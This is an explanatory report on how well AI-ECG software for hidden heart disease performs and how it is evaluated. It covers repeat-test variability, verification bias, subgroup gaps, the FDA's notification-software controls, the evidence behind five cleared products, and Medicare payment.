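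Misplaced electrodes are harder to catch because the tracing can still look ordinary. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk* (Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues, 2026) examines a Japanese ECG machine that estimates the risk of intermittent atrial fibrillation from an ECG in normal rhythm and reports it as one of four levels, from low to high. The researchers recorded 30 people with standard electrode positions, then moved the chest electrodes up or down one rib space, a common mistake.

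Moving the electrodes up changed the result by two or three levels in five of 30 people, and moving them down did so in seven. Repeating the standard recording changed it that much in four. Hamada and colleagues conclude that placement influences the result. It probably does, but a difference of one to three people is weak evidence, and it is more worrying that four people's results changed when the electrodes had not moved.

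### Repeating the ECG

When Hamada and colleagues reanalysed 60 stored recordings, every result stayed the same. The variation must therefore come from differences between recordings, though the researchers could not identify which differences mattered.

| Time between recordings | People | Same level | One level apart | Two or three levels apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 minutes | 149 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
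| About 15 minutes | 30 | 57% | 30% | 13% |

The researchers treat a one-level change as acceptable, but it can reverse a physician's decision about whether to order heart monitoring. If a hospital acted on the upper two levels, the decision would have changed for nine of the 30 people within about 15 minutes. One volunteer went from the lowest level to the highest. She was 28, below the machine's minimum age of 40, but leaving out everyone the manufacturer excludes did not make the results clearly more stable. Low-EF models may behave differently, so a hospital would need similar figures for its own product before it could interpret a second result.

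A repeat ECG makes most sense when the first recording was poor or the score was close to the threshold. It cannot correct an error that comes from the patient's own heart, because a conduction fault that causes an error in the first recording will probably cause it again 15 minutes later. If a hospital repeats only the positive ECGs and drops every flag that the second ECG doesn't confirm, it in effect raises its threshold, and some patients with the disease will lose their flag by chance. Hamada and colleagues suggest averaging several results or keeping the worst one. Averaging reduces chance variation, while keeping the worst result will produce more false alarms.

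### Earlier ECGs and blood tests

If older ECGs are on file, the hospital can run the model on them too. In *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram*, the model flagged nine of 28 patients on ECGs recorded a year before the MRI scan that established their disease. A positive result on an older ECG makes it less likely that the current one is a fluke of a single recording. A negative result does little to rule out the disease, since the other 19 patients also turned out to have it.

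A blood test for natriuretic peptides, hormones the heart releases when its walls stretch, provides evidence from outside the ECG. *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* notes that guidelines already recommend this test for detecting heart failure early. However, age, kidney disease and atrial fibrillation can raise peptide levels in someone with a normal EF, and obesity can lower them. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, a London study of an ECG-recording stethoscope, suggests that adding the blood test could improve prediction but leaves this for further research.

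In Carter's study, 30.5% of flagged patients had an EF of 40% or less. Suppose, for illustration, that a normal peptide level cuts the odds of low EF to a fifth. A flagged patient's chance of low EF would then fall to about 8%, still above the 5% threshold for an echocardiogram in the earlier example of weighing missed cases against unneeded scans. The blood test could help decide whom to scan first, but on these numbers it would not justify cancelling the scan.

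The blood test and the model may also miss the same patients. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, all the patients had the disease, but only 41% received a score above 50%. Scores tended to be lower in patients with lower peptide levels (correlation 0.41), and the median score was 1.9% in those whose ECG looked normal. Negative results on both tests are therefore less reassuring than they would be if the tests' errors were unrelated.

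### Asking a second model

A hospital could check a model's output by running another company's model on the same ECG. Suppose both models have a sensitivity and specificity of 86%, and 2% of patients have the disease. A patient flagged by one model then has an 11% chance of having the disease. If the two models' errors were unrelated, a patient flagged by both would have a 44% chance.

Two models that read the same ECG will probably make related errors. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes a study by Yagi and colleagues of four low-EF models, each trained on ECGs from a different region. All four did worse in patients with atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block or a paced rhythm, so training on different patients did not remove these shared weaknesses. Misplaced electrodes also affect both models' input, and if both models learned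 from echocardiograms, they may have learned the same errors.

Suppose that, of the patients the first model flagged, the second also flags 95% of the sick ones and 60%, rather than 14%, of the healthy ones. A patient flagged by both would then have only a 17% chance of disease. A disagreement would still be useful, because the second model would clear 40% of the false flags and only 5% of the true ones. A hospital can measure part of this overlap by running both models on patients with normal echocardiograms. It may have to do this itself. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a review, found a lack of studies comparing models that detect atrial fibrillation risk with one another.

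### The echocardiogram

An echocardiogram usually shows whether a low-EF flag was right, but EF measurements vary too. *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function*, a review of 19 studies, gives limits of agreement of about 13 percentage points in either direction for standard two-dimensional scans, meaning that roughly 95% of paired measurements should differ by less than that. In *Fully automated analysis of cardiotoxicity surveillance echocardiograms*, experts' EF readings from good-quality repeat scans differed by 6.4 points on average, and automated readings by 3.4. If a model flags a patient for an EF of 40% or less and the scan gives 62%, the flag was almost certainly wrong, but a result of 43% is too close to the cutoff for the physician to be sure.

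The echocardiogram also has to be done close in time to the ECG. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested a smaller version of EchoNext at another hospital system, pairing each ECG with an echocardiogram up to a year later. The median gap was two days, but Isleyen and Bulut (2026) point out in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation* that a scan many months later may reflect treatment or disease progression since the ECG.

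When a model flags possible intermittent atrial fibrillation, the physician needs a longer rhythm recording to check it. Even a normal recording can't rule out episodes at other times.

### Silent trials

Before showing a model's outputs to anyone, a hospital can run it on new ECGs and compare the outputs with what physicians later find. In such a silent trial, the outputs cannot influence treatment or the choice of whom to test.

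In *AI‐ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large‐Scale Telehealth Network*, Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues describe a test in Minas Gerais, Brazil, where a public network analyses about 7,000 ECGs a day. They ran a model that identifies normal ECGs on 10,369 live recordings, without showing its output to the cardiologists reading them. The cardiologists were interpreting these ECGs anyway, so the researchers could compare their readings with the model's output.

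A silent trial for a hidden condition does not automatically show whether the model was right. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that when EchoNext was run on nearly 85,000 patients, physicians did not know the model was running, and only some of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* estimates that scanning the other flagged patients might have found about 2,000 more cases, assuming the same rate of disease as in those who were scanned, though the published percentages give a number closer to 2,500. The true number is probably lower than that rate implies, because physicians had presumably already scanned many of the patients who looked most ill. Neither account gives the number of patients with disease among the roughly 77,000 who were not flagged, so the published figures aren't enough to calculate the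 model's sensitivity.

### Subgroups, machines and drift

A model with good overall accuracy can still work badly for some groups of patients. Postpartum women are among the patients Anumana's low-EF software is meant for. Yet in a study of 1,820 pregnant or recently pregnant women, Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues found a sensitivity of only 46.1% (*Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, 2026). About one in 24 women with a negative result had an EF of 40% or less. A version retrained on more patients, including about 38,000 women aged 18 to 49, had a sensitivity of 64.1%. The AUC also rose from 0.865 to 0.925, so a lower threshold can't explain all of the improvement.

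Unbalanced training data do not always cause such a gap. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* that a model for detecting low ejection fraction maintained its performance despite demographic imbalances in its training data.

A single hospital would struggle to detect a gap in a model's sensitivity between groups of patients. If the model finds 17 of 20 patients with low ejection fraction (EF) in some subgroup, its estimated sensitivity is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%. Carter and colleagues calculated that they needed 617 patients with low EF to test whether sensitivity exceeded 80%. At a prevalence of 2%, finding that many would require echocardiograms for about 31,000 people. Hospitals could pool their results, or start with groups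 in which similar models are known to do worse.

*Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* found that a model for detecting cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, performed better in some groups of patients than in others. The AUC was 0.92 in patients whose ECGs had unusually low voltages, but only 0.75 in those with ECG signs of thickened heart muscle and 0.76 in those with left bundle branch block. Low voltage is a textbook sign of amyloidosis, so the model did best in patients in whom an alert reader might already have suspected the disease.

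Differences between ECG machines are easy to confuse with differences between patients. In Adedinsewo's study, all the ECGs from Bionet machines came from Pakistan, and all those from Philips machines from one hospital in the US state of Georgia. A hospital that owns two makes of machine can compare them more fairly by recording the same patients on both.

A model's accuracy can also drift as patients, equipment or software change. The amyloidosis study tracked its model's accuracy by month and found no consistent decline. The yearly AUC stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 from 2019 to 2021. But the researchers had to leave out three months with only one to three cases each, so monthly accuracy is a poor way to detect drift when the disease is rare.

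Tracking the share of ECGs that produce a flag or an error gives a faster signal and requires no echocardiograms. If flags jump from 6% to 10% of ECGs in the week new machines arrive, someone should find out why. Software updates also need checking. The retrained version of Anumana's model has a threshold of 0.1078 instead of 0.55995, so the same score can mean something different. Staff can run a fixed set of stored ECGs through both versions to see which patients would gain or lose a flag.

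### Verification bias

Suppose a hospital uses a low-EF model with a sensitivity and specificity of 86% on 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have low EF. Physicians order echocardiograms for half of the flagged patients and 5% of the others (in EAGLE, clinicians scanned about half and 17%, respectively). The hospital calculates the model's accuracy from the scanned patients alone.

| | All patients | Scanned patients |
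|---|---|---|
| Low EF, flagged | 172 | 86 |
| Low EF, not flagged | 28 | 1.4 |
| No low EF, flagged | 1,372 | 686 |
| No low EF, not flagged | 8,428 | 421.4 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 98% |
| Specificity | 86% | 38% |

This distortion is called verification bias. Sensitivity looks nearly perfect because most of the patients the model missed never had a scan, so they aren't counted. Specificity looks very low because the calculation leaves out most of the healthy patients the model correctly did not flag. The PPV is still right, at 11%, as long as the flagged patients who were scanned are typical of everyone flagged.

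To correct the bias, the hospital lets each scanned patient stand for similar patients who had no scan. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of scanned patients with low EF who did and did not have a flag, and let *c* and *d* be the same numbers for scanned patients without low EF. If the chance of a scan was *v*₁ with a flag and *v*₀ without one, then:

sensitivity = (*a*/*v*₁) / (*a*/*v*₁ + *b*/*v*₀)

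specificity = (*d*/*v*₀) / (*c*/*v*₁ + *d*/*v*₀)

Here each scanned patient with a flag counts as two people (1/0.5), and each one without a flag counts as 20 (1/0.05). The 86 detected cases become 172 and the 1.4 missed cases become 28, which gives the true sensitivity of 86%. Specificity also returns to 86%.

The bias can be large in real screening. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* reports on ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the valves. The researchers calculated a sensitivity of 80.3% and a specificity of 89.0% using only people with a confirmed result. After they statistically estimated the missing results, sensitivity fell to 60.0% and specificity rose to 96.3%.

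Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance, because each missed case that a scan reveals counts 20 times. A hospital would find 1.4 of these cases on average, but the actual number will vary. If it finds one, it will estimate sensitivity at about 90%, and if it finds three, about 74%. About a quarter of the time it will find none and estimate sensitivity at 100%.

The formula also assumes that, among patients with the same output, physicians chose at random whom to scan. But a breathless patient with swollen legs is likely to get a scan whatever the model's output. If physicians scanned 25% of the missed patients instead of 5%, they would find seven. The hospital would count those seven as 140 and estimate sensitivity at only 55%. The hospital can reduce this error by estimating each patient's chance of a scan from symptoms and history as well as the flag, but only if the records contain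 the physicians' reasons for ordering scans.

Scanning a random sample of unflagged patients avoids that problem. But only 28 of the 8,456 unflagged patients in the example have low EF, so the hospital would need about 3,000 scans to find ten of them. It would need fewer if it sampled more heavily where missed cases are more likely. Suppose 20 of the 28 are among the 1,000 unflagged patients with the highest scores. Scanning half of those 1,000 and 2% of the rest would take about 650 scans and find about ten missed cases. The same weighting would correct for the uneven sampling. A hospital whose product reports only "yes" or "no" would need the manufacturer to supply the scores.

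### The errors clinicians see

Physicians' own experience has the same bias, and nobody corrects for it. In the example, physicians would see 686 flags followed by a scan that did not find low EF, 86 correct flags, and one or two missed cases. The model would seem to raise many false alarms but hardly ever miss low EF, although it actually misses one case in seven. Physicians could also become reluctant to order scans after seeing eight out of nine fail to find low EF, even though an 11% chance of finding it may well justify a scan.

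The way a hospital delivers results can add to the imbalance. Barry and colleagues explain that clinicians in EAGLE received emails only about positive results, so a clinician whose unflagged patient later turned out to have a low EF might never learn that the model had missed it.

If physicians trust negative results so much that they stop scanning unflagged patients altogether, the hospital will find no missed cases and the model's apparent sensitivity will rise to 100%, even if the model is missing disease. Rule-based programs are less prone to this, because readers can notice what the software left out, as physicians at Cedars-Sinai did with pacemakers.

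Hospitals could give clinicians some of the missing feedback by having software look up a patient's last AI-ECG output whenever an echocardiogram shows low EF, and notify the clinician if that output was negative. The notice should include the model's corrected sensitivity, because a clinician who hears of three missed cases can't tell whether the model misses 5% or 50% of patients with low EF.

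## What the FDA requires and what evidence cleared devices rest on

A company normally needs permission from the FDA before it can sell AI-ECG software to US hospitals. Agency staff look mainly at how accurately the software sorts stored ECGs and whether a small group of users understands its output. The published evidence for the five products compared below includes no measurement of how physicians used the output in practice or whether patients were better off.

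### Old and new device types

Companies usually seek clearance for ordinary ECG-reading software through the 510(k) process, by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Innolitics counts 48 ECG products among 97 cleared cardiology devices that use AI. ECG products that replace or speed up a human reader typically fall under two long-standing product codes, DPS and MHX, even if they use a neural network instead of rules.

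Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, had no such predicate. Its maker, Viz.ai, applied for De Novo classification, and the FDA created a new device type called "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". Products of this type suggest that a patient may have a heart condition and should have further tests. They work from non-invasive measurements taken in routine care, look for a single condition and do not provide a diagnosis. The type excludes software that detects rhythm disorders.

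The FDA classifies ECG software by its medical purpose, not its technology. A neural network that detects atrial fibrillation on a tracing counts as ordinary interpretation software, while one that flags low ejection fraction counts as notification software. The division depends roughly on whether a physician can check the finding on the tracing. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is an exception, because software that flags it counts as notification software even though the condition often leaves visible signs.

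Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, reports that the classification has applied since 3 August 2023, although the formal order took effect only on 11 September 2026. The FDA's list of device news, *CDRH New* (2026), includes the notice under 10 September. The order changed little for manufacturers, who had already been using the classification for three years.

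Anumana named Viz HCM as the predicate for its low-EF model, which the FDA cleared on 28 September 2023, eight weeks after creating the new device type. Innolitics' *Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* lists five low-EF products cleared by September 2025: two versions from Anumana and one each from Eko Health, Tempus AI and Bunkerhill Health.

A device can be "substantially equivalent" to its predicate without being equally accurate. EchoNext, which looks for structural heart disease, also has Viz HCM as its predicate. In the companies' own tests, EchoNext wrongly flagged 24.8% of patients without the disease it looks for, compared with 0.9% for Viz HCM. In Innolitics' copy of the EchoNext summary, the comparison covers intended use, principles of operation, technology, and whether any differences raise new questions about safety and effectiveness.

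### The special controls

Every product of this type must meet the special controls that the FDA set when it granted Viz.ai's application. The agency identified four risks: wrong results that lead to wrong treatment or diagnosis, a model that works badly for some patients, use on unsuitable patients or with unsuitable equipment, and overreliance on the output when deciding about follow-up.

For clinical testing, a company must use real-world records from representative patients at three or more geographically diverse sites, none of which supplied training data. It must include enough patients from important groups to estimate accuracy in each, explain how it decided who had the disease, and report results by site, demographic group and recording equipment. It must also show that the output is consistent across the full range of inputs. The controls set no minimum accuracy, but the company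 must justify its performance goals given the risks of the follow-up tests.

These conditions leave room for interpretation. Viz.ai's three sites were two hospitals in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem. Their patients differed somewhat in ethnicity, but testing a model at hospitals so close together provides only weak evidence that it works in the rest of the country.

The company must also document the software, explain how different ECG machines could affect it, and test it in the system where it will run. It has to conduct a human factors assessment, in which it watches intended users work with the product to evaluate the risk that they will misinterpret the output.

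The remaining controls cover labelling. Besides warning against skipping follow-up because no flag appears, the label must state the minimum performance users should expect and warn that the output alone may not justify further testing. This last warning fits poorly with the official definition, which describes the output as "the basis for further testing". If a patient feels well and the tracing looks normal, a flag may be the physician's only reason to order an echocardiogram. The labelling rules don't settle whether that is reason enough. An echocardiogram is safe enough that a modest chance of disease can justify one, as the earlier example of weighing missed cases against unneeded scans showed.

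Tempus AI sets clearer limits on the use of its software for pulmonary hypertension, or high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-PH* (2026) reproduces the company's warnings that physicians should not start treatment because of a result, or order an invasive test, such as passing a catheter into the right side of the heart, based on the result alone. How much physicians should rely on a result therefore depends on what the next step could do to the patient. The company also warns against testing the same patient twice within 12 months, so a physician who doubts a result cannot check it by repeating the ECG.

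### How companies tested for overreliance

The FDA relies on labelling and human factors assessment to guard against overreliance. In the assessment for Viz HCM, 16 users worked through two scenarios without making an error in using the software. All of them understood the flag and showed that they would not rely on it to make a diagnosis, though one did not acknowledge the flag during the session.

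Sixteen people are too few to rule out a common problem. If 17% of users would make an error, a test of 16 people would still find no errors about one time in 20. The one unacknowledged flag is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 30%.

The test also measured understanding more than reliance. A physician can rely too much on the software by ordering a needless test after a flag or skipping a needed one when no flag appears. None of the published findings concerns an unflagged patient or a wrong flag. Interviews after the Chinese knee MRI experiment also showed that clinicians' own accounts of how they use AI can be wrong.

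All the users in the Viz HCM test were cardiologists. The FDA considered this adequate because other clinicians would probably be more inclined to refer patients for follow-up, the product's purpose. That may be true, but nobody tested it. In EAGLE, primary care clinicians ordered an echocardiogram for only half of their flagged patients. The trial had no cardiologists for comparison, so it doesn't refute the FDA's assumption, but it does show that clinicians often don't follow up on a flag. Being more inclined to refer patients also wouldn't stop a clinician from skipping follow-up when the software doesn't flag a patient.

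EchoNext's human factors test had 15 participants. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, they made no errors and had no close calls, but the summary does not describe their tasks. For ECG-PH, Tempus searched FDA databases for possible use errors and assessed usability, but did not publish the number of participants. Anumana's summaries only list human factors among the completed tests.

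Another difficulty is that most of these products have no screen of their own. Viz HCM has a built-in viewer, but EchoNext, Tempus ECG-PH and Anumana's models pass their results to other software, such as the patient's electronic record. One hospital could show "Detected" in red beside the ECG while another put it on a page that clinicians seldom open, as happened with the report in EAGLE. A usability test of one display is poor evidence about the other. The special controls require warnings in the labelling but do not require the hospital's software to show them next to the result.

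### The evidence behind five products

All four companies tested their software on existing records. The table gives the main results from the FDA's summaries.

| Product and decision date | Patients or ECGs in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Published size of usability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viz HCM, August 2023 | 3,196 from three hospitals | 68.4% | 99.1% | 16 |
| Anumana low EF, September 2023 | 13,960 usable records from four health systems | 84.5% | 83.6% | Not given |
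| Anumana cardiac amyloidosis, April 2026 | 25,525 from four health systems | 78.9% | 91.2% | Not given |
| EchoNext, June 2026 | 102,219 from four health systems | 73.7% | 75.2% | 15 |
| Tempus ECG-PH, August 2026 | 1,016 from three sites | 87.9% | 71.5% | Not given |

EchoNext's study is by far the largest, but its summary calls it a retrospective evaluation in one passage and says in another that the patients were "prospectively enrolled". In a prospective study, researchers recruit patients before they know the results. EchoNext's patients were consecutive people who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other, both apparently ordered by their own clinicians. The study was therefore most likely retrospective, and Innolitics also classifies it that way. The difference matters because a prospective study could have recorded what clinicians did next, or included people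 whose clinicians saw no reason to order an echocardiogram.

#### Who counted as ill

A model's measured accuracy depends on how the company decided who had the disease. For Viz HCM, one cardiologist reviewed each patient's chart and any available imaging. A patient could count as free of the disease because the chart did not mention it. At the 0.2% prevalence that the FDA used, about six of the 2,905 patients counted as disease-free would have had undiagnosed disease, so a few of the 25 flags counted as false positives could have been correct.

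The FDA reports that the cardiologist's guidelines used the Cornell or Sokolow-Lyon criteria, which are rules for detecting thickened heart muscle from the height of the waves on an ECG. If the cardiologist used these criteria to help decide who had the disease, Viz.ai was partly testing its model against signs in the same ECG signal the model reads, which could have made the model look better than it is. It is unclear from the summary how much weight the cardiologist gave the criteria compared with the imaging.

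Tempus AI's software is meant to detect pulmonary hypertension, an average pressure above 20 mmHg in the artery to the lungs, but its headline sensitivity of 87.9% excludes patients whose catheter readings were above 20 and below 25. Including those milder cases lowered sensitivity to 82.7%, according to the summary Innolitics reproduces. Patients counted as healthy on the basis of an echocardiogram had to have normal heart function and no sign of pulmonary hypertension on the scan. In practice, patients with breathlessness or swollen legs often have other heart problems, and the software may raise more false alarms among them. Specificity was 65.2% among people whose pressure was measured directly with a catheter, although this group was small.

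About three-quarters of the patients in that test had pulmonary hypertension, but the company assumed a prevalence of 5.6% to calculate its PPV of 15.5%. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) gives a prevalence of roughly 1% in the whole population and up to 10% in people over 65. The PPV would therefore be much lower if a hospital ignored the label and ran the software on everyone.

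In the study of its amyloidosis model, Anumana used the ECG and echocardiogram recorded closest to the date of diagnosis. The FDA cleared the product to help detect the disease earlier, but by the time of diagnosis the disease may have changed the ECG more than it had a year before. The study shows that the model can recognise patients at about the time doctors already do. Testing it on the same patients' older ECGs would show how much earlier it could have flagged them.

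#### What counted as success

The companies set very different performance goals. Anumana required sensitivity and specificity above 80% for low EF. For amyloidosis, it required sensitivity of at least 75% and specificity of at least 80%. Tempus AI needed only to show, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity was above 70% and specificity above 60%. EchoNext met all its goals, but the summary doesn't list them. Its label for severely thickened heart muscle passed with a sensitivity of 48.2%, so the sensitivity goal for that label must have been lower.

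How unusable recordings are counted can decide whether a product passes. The FDA summary for Anumana's low-EF software leaves out ECGs that failed the quality checks. If the company had counted them as wrong answers, as Carter and colleagues did in their second calculation, the product would have missed its 80% sensitivity goal. Excluding them is defensible, since the software reports an error instead of a false "Not Detected" and staff can record the ECG again.

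#### Results for different patients

The special controls require companies to report results for subgroups, but do not require equal results. Viz HCM detected 75.0% of the men with the disease and 61.2% of the women, a difference that chance alone would produce in only about one in a hundred studies. Its AUC was slightly higher in women (0.979 compared with 0.971), and it raised fewer false alarms among them. The model therefore separates women with the disease from those without it at least as well as it does for men, but its single threshold is too strict for women. A lower threshold for women could find more cases but would also raise some false alarms. Until the threshold is lowered, physicians should be less reassured by a missing flag when the patient is a woman.

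The amyloidosis model's performance varied more widely between patient groups. In the FDA summary, sensitivity was 87.6% for one main form of the disease, 69.4% for a hereditary form, and 66.2% in people with a body mass index of 35 or more. Sensitivity and specificity were lower in Black participants (76% and 88.0%) than in White participants (80.6% and 91.6%). The model also performed worse in patients with heart failure, arrhythmias or nerve damage, though these are among the conditions that make a patient eligible for the test.

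Specificity was 80.3% on ECGs from GE Healthcare machines and 92.9% on those from Philips, so the software wrongly flagged healthy patients nearly three times as often on GE recordings. The FDA notes that differences between hospitals may explain some of this gap. A hospital with GE machines would still be wise to check its own false-positive rate before relying on the overall specificity of 91.2%.

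EchoNext's summary contains much less of this information. It lists the subgroups the company analysed and reports that the software met its goals in all of them, but gives no figures. A physician who wants to know how well the software works in women or on a particular machine would need the full labelling.

### One condition or several

The device type covers software that identifies a single condition, while EchoNext can report structural heart disease and six specific forms of it. The FDA seems to handle this by giving each kind of finding its own product code. For example, the FDA entry for valvular regurgitation (leaking valves) covers software that suggests the likelihood of that disease alone. EchoNext combines six such codes in one product, so each output formally counts as a single-condition notification.

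"Structural heart disease" is still a collection of conditions, and a physician may respond differently to seven possible outputs than to one. A physician who reads "aortic stenosis" may look for a narrowed valve and pay less attention to the rest of the heart, even though most of the aortic stenosis labels in the company's test were wrong. The usability test with 15 participants was a good opportunity to check for this, but no such check appears in the published account.

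### Changing the software after clearance

Companies used to need a new application for most major changes to a cleared model. They can now ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes and how the company will test them. The company can then release versions that follow the plan without another review, which can save months. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency received the application for Tempus ECG-PH on 24 November 2025 and cleared it, along with a change plan, on 21 August 2026.

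The FDA allows Tempus AI to retrain its model and add support for more ECG machines. The company must lock each new version before release, so the software cannot keep learning from a hospital's patients. It must also keep its test data separate from its training data.

The plan for Anumana's amyloidosis model has a stricter-sounding rule that a retrained version must beat the previous one on both sensitivity and specificity, including the lower ends of their confidence intervals. Anumana therefore can't gain sensitivity just by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. At least 20% of the test data must be new each time.

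But the rule sets no minimum size for the improvement. If Anumana compared the old model with an equally good new one on the same records, the new model would score better on each measure about half the time by chance, and on both about a quarter of the time. If the company tried four such models, there would be a 68% chance that at least one passed. The published summary mentions no limit on attempts, though the full plan may contain one. Since up to 80% of the test data can be old, repeated attempts could also favour models that happen to suit those records.

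The standard for adding ECG machines is looser. Performance on a new machine has to exceed the lowest level found on the machines in the original study, plus any gain from retraining. The lowest specificity for any manufacturer in that study was 80.3%, so a new machine could apparently qualify with a specificity well below the overall 91.2%.

Anumana will tell users about updates through revised labelling, release notes or similar messages. A clinician who has spent a year learning how often the old version is wrong may not see these messages. Trials can also become outdated, because a company may have replaced the model by the time a hospital reads the results.

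### Generative AI

Each of the five products returns one of a few fixed results rather than free text, and the companies tested how often those results were right. Such testing would be hard to apply to a chatbot that describes an ECG in its own words. The controls require evidence of consistent output, but the chatbots that Stelling and colleagues tested sometimes gave different answers to the same question about the same ECG.

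The FDA regulates software according to the use its maker intends. A company that sells a general chatbot and doesn't claim it can read ECGs may therefore avoid these requirements, even though physicians can upload an ECG to it. If a chat service uses EchoNext, the clearance covers EchoNext's flag and its six labels, but not any explanation of the waves or suggestion about treatment that the chatbot adds.

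### The Queen of Hearts authorisation

The FDA's De Novo authorisation of Queen of Hearts, the model for detecting blocked coronary arteries, became public in September 2026. De Novo means that no existing device type fitted the product. The notification software category would have suited it poorly. The FDA accepted false positives from Viz HCM on the grounds that routine follow-up tests carry little risk, but a false occlusion alert can send a patient straight to an invasive procedure, and a missed occlusion can delay a team that the patient needs within minutes.

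Other companies can now use Queen of Hearts as a predicate, so the conditions attached to it are likely to shape later occlusion detectors, just as Viz HCM's conditions shaped the products in the table.

For an emergency department, a device's exact indication matters more than whether the device is authorised. The indication determines which clinicians may use the output, for which patients, and whether they may treat a negative result as a reason not to call the catheterization team. Which patients the supporting study included matters just as much, because the model's specificity ranged from about 51% among patients for whom someone had already called the team to 99% among all patients with chest pain.

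European approval is separate from the FDA's. In the European Union, a certification body designated by a national authority assesses such software, and the permitted users, patients and features can differ from those in the United States. An American hospital that reads about good results in Europe should check that its own version has the same features and permitted uses.

### What Medicare pays for

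Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays about $136 per AI-ECG assessment in 2026. At that rate, it would have spent $1.9 million on the 13,960 usable ECGs in Anumana's low-EF study, or about $2,050 for each patient the software correctly flagged. In a group where only 2% of people have low EF, the cost would be about $8,000 per correct flag.

Those figures still make the software look cheaper than it is, because physicians would have found some of the patients anyway and would ignore some of the flags. EAGLE found that alerts led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. At $136 per patient, each extra diagnosis costs roughly $27,000, before the cost of any scans. This could still be good value if early treatment prevents enough illness. But a payment per assessment is the same whether the clinician orders a scan or never opens the result,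 so hospitals and manufacturers have little reason to find out which happens.

### Is accuracy enough?

Clearance of one of these products means that the software separated patients with and without a disease well enough to meet the company's goals. It doesn't establish whether physicians order more of the right scans or whether patients live longer. EAGLE answered the question about scans for one low-EF model in one health system.

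There are good reasons not to demand such a trial before every clearance. A false flag usually leads to an ultrasound, which carries little physical risk and corrects the error. A missed patient is no worse off than they would have been without the software, as long as nobody takes the missing flag as reassurance. Trials also have to be large. Researchers need about 11,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in diagnoses that EAGLE found, and a trial of deaths would often need many more. The result would depend partly on how each hospital delivers its alerts, so it might not hold elsewhere.

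The argument about missed patients assumes that clinicians would scan fewer of the people EchoNext doesn't flag. None of the published usability tests measured this, but a rough calculation suggests that the harm would usually be limited. Among 1,000 people, 50 of them with structural heart disease, EchoNext would flag 37 of the 50 and miss 13. If flags raised the share of patients scanned by 11.5 percentage points, as in EAGLE, about four more of the 37 would get a scan. Clinicians in EAGLE scanned 17% of their unflagged patients, so even if they had stopped scanning such patients altogether, only about two of the 13 would have lost a scan. The harm could outweigh the benefit in a clinic where many of the missed patients have symptoms. If a third of them would normally get a scan, and clinicians skipped those scans because of the negative result, the scans lost would cancel out the scans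 gained.

The FDA can therefore reasonably accept accuracy studies for software that leads to an ultrasound, especially if the evidence from EAGLE and similar trials continues to hold. This reasoning does not extend to occlusion alerts, because a false alarm or a missed occlusion can do serious harm before another test corrects it. So it is worth having evidence about how emergency teams respond to wrong alerts before they start using a product.

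Even for the lower-risk products, the FDA could ask manufacturers for more after clearance. Manufacturers already have to report device-related adverse events, as the FDA reminded Anumana in its letter to the company. But if software misses a weak heart, the physician may never find out, or may not connect a later illness with an ECG from the year before. The special controls for notification software do not require companies to report how many flags led to a test, or how many of those tests found disease. Companies with change control plans must already collect new patient records to validate retrained models, and those records could also show what the physicians did.
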